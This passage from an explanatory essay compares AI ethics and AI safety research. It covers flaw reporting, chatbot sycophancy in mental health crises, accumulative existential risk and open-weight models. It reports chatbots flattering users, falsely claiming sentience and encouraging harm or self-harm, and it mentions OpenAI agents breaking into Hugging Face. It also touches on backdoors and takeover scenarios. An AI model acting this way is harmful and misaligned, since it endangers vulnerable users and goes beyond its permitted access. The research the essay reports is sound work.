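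They also checked only 100 of the roughly 3,360 papers that the model first classed as disengaged. If the model misclassified 2% of the 3,360, about 67 more papers belong in the other three rows, which now total 163. Moving them could noticeably change the comparison between ethics and safety papers, but the share of disengaged papers would still be above 93%.

Some topics appeared almost entirely in one field. Only ethics papers used words about racial disparity, injustice and face recognition, or discussed recourse, which is a person's ability to challenge or reverse an automated decision. Only safety papers discussed self-improving AI systems and backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a model. Papers that engaged with the other field mostly discussed values and governance. None of these 59 papers dealt with making models robust against attack, compared with about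 a fifth of the papers that did not engage with the other field.

### The problems they share

The two fields overlap most often on the question of whose values a model should follow. Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that learns from people's ratings which answers they prefer. Safety researchers study how to make a chatbot follow those preferences reliably. Ethics researchers ask who gave the ratings and what happens to people who would have rated differently. Reward models and similar methods came up in 25% of bridging papers, 38% of confrontational papers and 10% of disengaged papers. Some researchers want to include more people's values in the training, while others doubt that anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target.

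Researchers in both fields also want to understand opaque systems, though for different reasons. Someone refused a loan needs to know what to change or how to appeal, while an engineer worried about deception needs to know what is happening inside the model. Roytburg and Miller suggest using safety researchers' interpretability methods in the audits that ethics researchers call for. Experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that these methods would help auditors much more to detect lies than to measure a gap between two groups.

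Outside testers in both fields depend on companies for access. A company's terms of use may forbid a test, so researchers who run it without permission risk losing their accounts or being sued. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor", in which companies would promise not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. It would protect someone looking for racial bias as well as someone checking whether a model helps with weapons, and more than 100 researchers signed an open letter in support. But companies still set the terms of important investigations, as OpenAI did after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

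In 2025 Longpre and many of the same people proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and a way to pass reports on to every company affected, since a trick that defeats one chatbot's safeguards may well defeat another's. Flaw reporting is an obvious subject for cooperation between the two fields, but few papers treat it as one. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 13 of the 38 bridging papers from safety discussed public oversight, including audits and incident reports, compared with 1 of the 21 from ethics. The ethics count is low because ethics researchers, who have studied audits for years, have mostly written about them without discussing safety research.

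### What has come of joint projects

Roytburg and Miller want the fields to share benchmarks, conference tracks and review panels. One of their ideas is a test that a model passes only if it resists attempts to get around its safeguards and also treats groups equally. Such a test could reveal conflicts between the two goals. For example, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. The two results would have to be reported separately, because a combined score could hide such a conflict.

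The main joint organisation is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). It has become a working academic venue, with 2026 proceedings of more than 650 pages. But Roytburg and Miller, who published their study in those proceedings, point out that IASEAI's call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

Governments have brought some researchers from the two fields together. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which 30 countries backed, has a section on bias and also covers privacy, jobs and the environment. Its authors include Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who helped run the follow-up to Gender Shades. Roytburg and Miller's criticism that the report largely neglects bias and fairness is therefore too harsh.

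### Chatbots and mental health crises

The two fields complement each other best in research on chatbots that flatter users or make a mental health crisis worse. Each identified part of the problem early. The ethics paper "Stochastic Parrots" warned about reading meaning into fluent text. In 2023, safety researchers found that training on people's ratings can encourage sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy.

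*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines present harm through 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from chatbots. One user died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked 560 of them by hand. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. About one in three times that a user talked about wanting to hurt someone, the chatbot's reply was encouraging.

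These logs show in detail what can go wrong, but not how often it does, because the researchers sought out people who had been harmed. They also can't prove that a chatbot caused someone's delusions, since a person who is becoming ill may use a chatbot more.

Only companies have the records to estimate how common such conversations are. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal intent, according to The Star (2025). With 800 million weekly users, those shares would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Many of them would have been in crisis even if they had never used ChatGPT, so these figures don't measure how many people it harmed.

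Safety researchers contributed evidence about a possible cause that the victims' logs alone could not have provided. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common of the severe problems, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Even a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the worse reply higher. A company that trains its chatbot on such ratings may therefore be rewarding the behaviour it wants to prevent.

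It is tempting to think that only irrational people are at risk. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) argues otherwise, using a mathematical model of a user who updates their beliefs perfectly by the rules of probability. A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose someone gives an idea a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9, and thinks the chatbot is twice as likely to agree if the idea is true. After five agreements, which the user treats as independent evidence, the odds are:

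(1/9) × 2⁵ = 32/9

That is a probability of 78%. The arithmetic is correct, but if the chatbot would have agreed anyway, its agreement was not evidence.

OpenAI also tried to fix the problem. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts and reports 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of what the company wanted. Experts who compared the new model's answers with those of the older GPT-4o found a smaller reduction of 39–52%. On test prompts about psychosis, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI cautioned that the error rates don't represent ordinary use because it had built its new tests around cases its existing models handled badly. That choice also exaggerates the improvement, since almost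 any other model would do better on cases chosen for the old one's failures.

Outside researchers later measured how large this effect can be. Moore, Mock and colleagues' *DelusionEval* (2026) took excerpts of up to 20 messages from 18 harmed users' conversations, gave them to newer models and scored the replies. The rate of delusion-related behaviour in the original excerpts was 86.2%, but the researchers had chosen those excerpts because they were harmful. Most of the original replies came from GPT-4o, yet its rate was only 50.3% when the researchers ran it again on the same excerpts. The fair comparison is therefore between GPT-4o's second run and GPT-5.4, which scored 15.6%, a drop of about two-thirds. OpenAI's progress seems real, although Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1%.

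When the researchers lengthened conversations by adding 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A company that tests only short conversations will probably underestimate the risk to its heaviest users. The researchers scored each reply separately, so they couldn't tell whether a better answer early on would have changed the rest of the conversation.

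The two fields mostly did this work separately, but they shared some tools and people. The DelusionEval team ran its tests with Inspect, software from the UK AI Security Institute, and one team member, Jacy Reese Anthis, had also worked on the bedtime-story tests of gender bias. Nobody has yet combined a company's full records with information about what happened to its users afterwards, which would be the best way to find out how many people chatbots have harmed.

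### Can many small harms add up to a catastrophe?

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, tries to connect the two fields' subjects. She calls the usual fear "decisive" risk, in which a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In her alternative, "accumulative" risk, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

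In her example, set in 2040, fake media have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has worn away people's rights, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments are too busy with problems at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

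The argument is easier to examine as a simple product:

chance of collapse = chance of a large shock × chance that society can't recover from it

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of such a shock is 10% and that present harms raise the chance of no recovery from 1% to 3%. The chance of collapse then triples, from 0.1% to 0.3%, even though the shock is no more likely. Nobody has measured the real numbers, and Kasirzadeh says that researchers still need ways to recognise dangerous thresholds and to simulate how the harms interact.

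She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is evidence that local shocks can spread worldwide, but not that they can cause an irreversible collapse, since it did not cause one.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a stronger objection. He argues that in stories like this one, every reaction makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Real people protest, organise and pass laws. The Grok affair supports him, since public anger helped bring about an EU ban within a year. He overstates his case slightly, because Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries and for citizens who resist surveillance, although in her account their resistance leads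 to even more surveillance.

For some harms, Kasirzadeh's idea gives both fields a reason to study the same thing. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, is an existential-risk paper that cites the idea as related work. It describes people losing influence as AI takes over their roles in the economy, culture and government. Sharma and colleagues link their study of Claude to this scenario. They suggest that if people who let AI make their judgements outcompete those who don't, important work will reflect human values less and less. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes gradual loss of control among its catastrophic risks. It concludes that managing this risk would partly mean making sure that people's social and economic needs are met, which a labour researcher could support without believing that AI poses an extinction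 risk.

The idea also has practical consequences. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI for decisive risks and, for accumulative risks, a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share their findings. Financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system in a similar way.

Kasirzadeh's argument that social harms from AI could accumulate into a collapse doesn't apply well to some harms. Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Detroit was a serious injustice, but it probably did nothing to bring civilisation closer to collapse. Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social risk has existential implications. Researchers who ranked harms only by their contribution to a possible collapse would put his case near the bottom, and most ethics researchers would reject that ranking.

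The word "accumulative" can also cover harms with no link to extinction. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) use it in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* for harm that builds up through repeated use, such as when a chatbot keeps reassuring someone until they stop considering other views. They want such risks to get sustained attention alongside existential ones. This is a good reason to study users over months instead of grading a chatbot's answers one at a time, but it leaves the two research agendas separate.

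### Reasons to stay separate

Ethics researchers have good reasons not to merge with a field whose members mostly work at AI companies or depend on a few large donors. Google's treatment of Gebru and Mitchell showed how easily a company can remove its critics. A joint institute funded by the same companies might find it harder to publish an audit that embarrassed them. Safety researchers also have reason to be cautious, since they could lose some access to unreleased models if companies saw them as campaigners.

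The fields also answer to different people. Someone working with welfare claimants has to help them with this year's decisions, and may reasonably lose patience with a partner who keeps returning to superintelligence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour more cooperation, but only on shared problems, and they don't ask the two communities to merge. They note that separate groups can explore different ideas without diluting them, and that a company can borrow the other field's language as cover while changing nothing. Their approach seems sensible, because researchers can share a reporting form or a set of chat logs without agreeing about what matters most.

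Sometimes the policies themselves conflict, most clearly over open-weight models. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, anyone can download, study and change the model. Auditors no longer need the company's permission, and users are less exposed if the company changes its plans. But anyone can also remove the safeguards, and the company can't recall the copies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identified 15 themes in the 163 papers that weren't classed as disengaged. Openness was the only theme whose frequency differed significantly between the coexistence, bridging and confrontation papers.

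The disagreement over open models isn't always between the two fields. Campaigners against nudification tools have good reason to fear image models that anyone can modify, while safety researchers outside the large companies often need open models for their experiments. Releasing a model in stages, first to vetted testers and then more widely, can satisfy both sides for a while. But the company eventually has to decide whether to publish the weights, which can't be undone.
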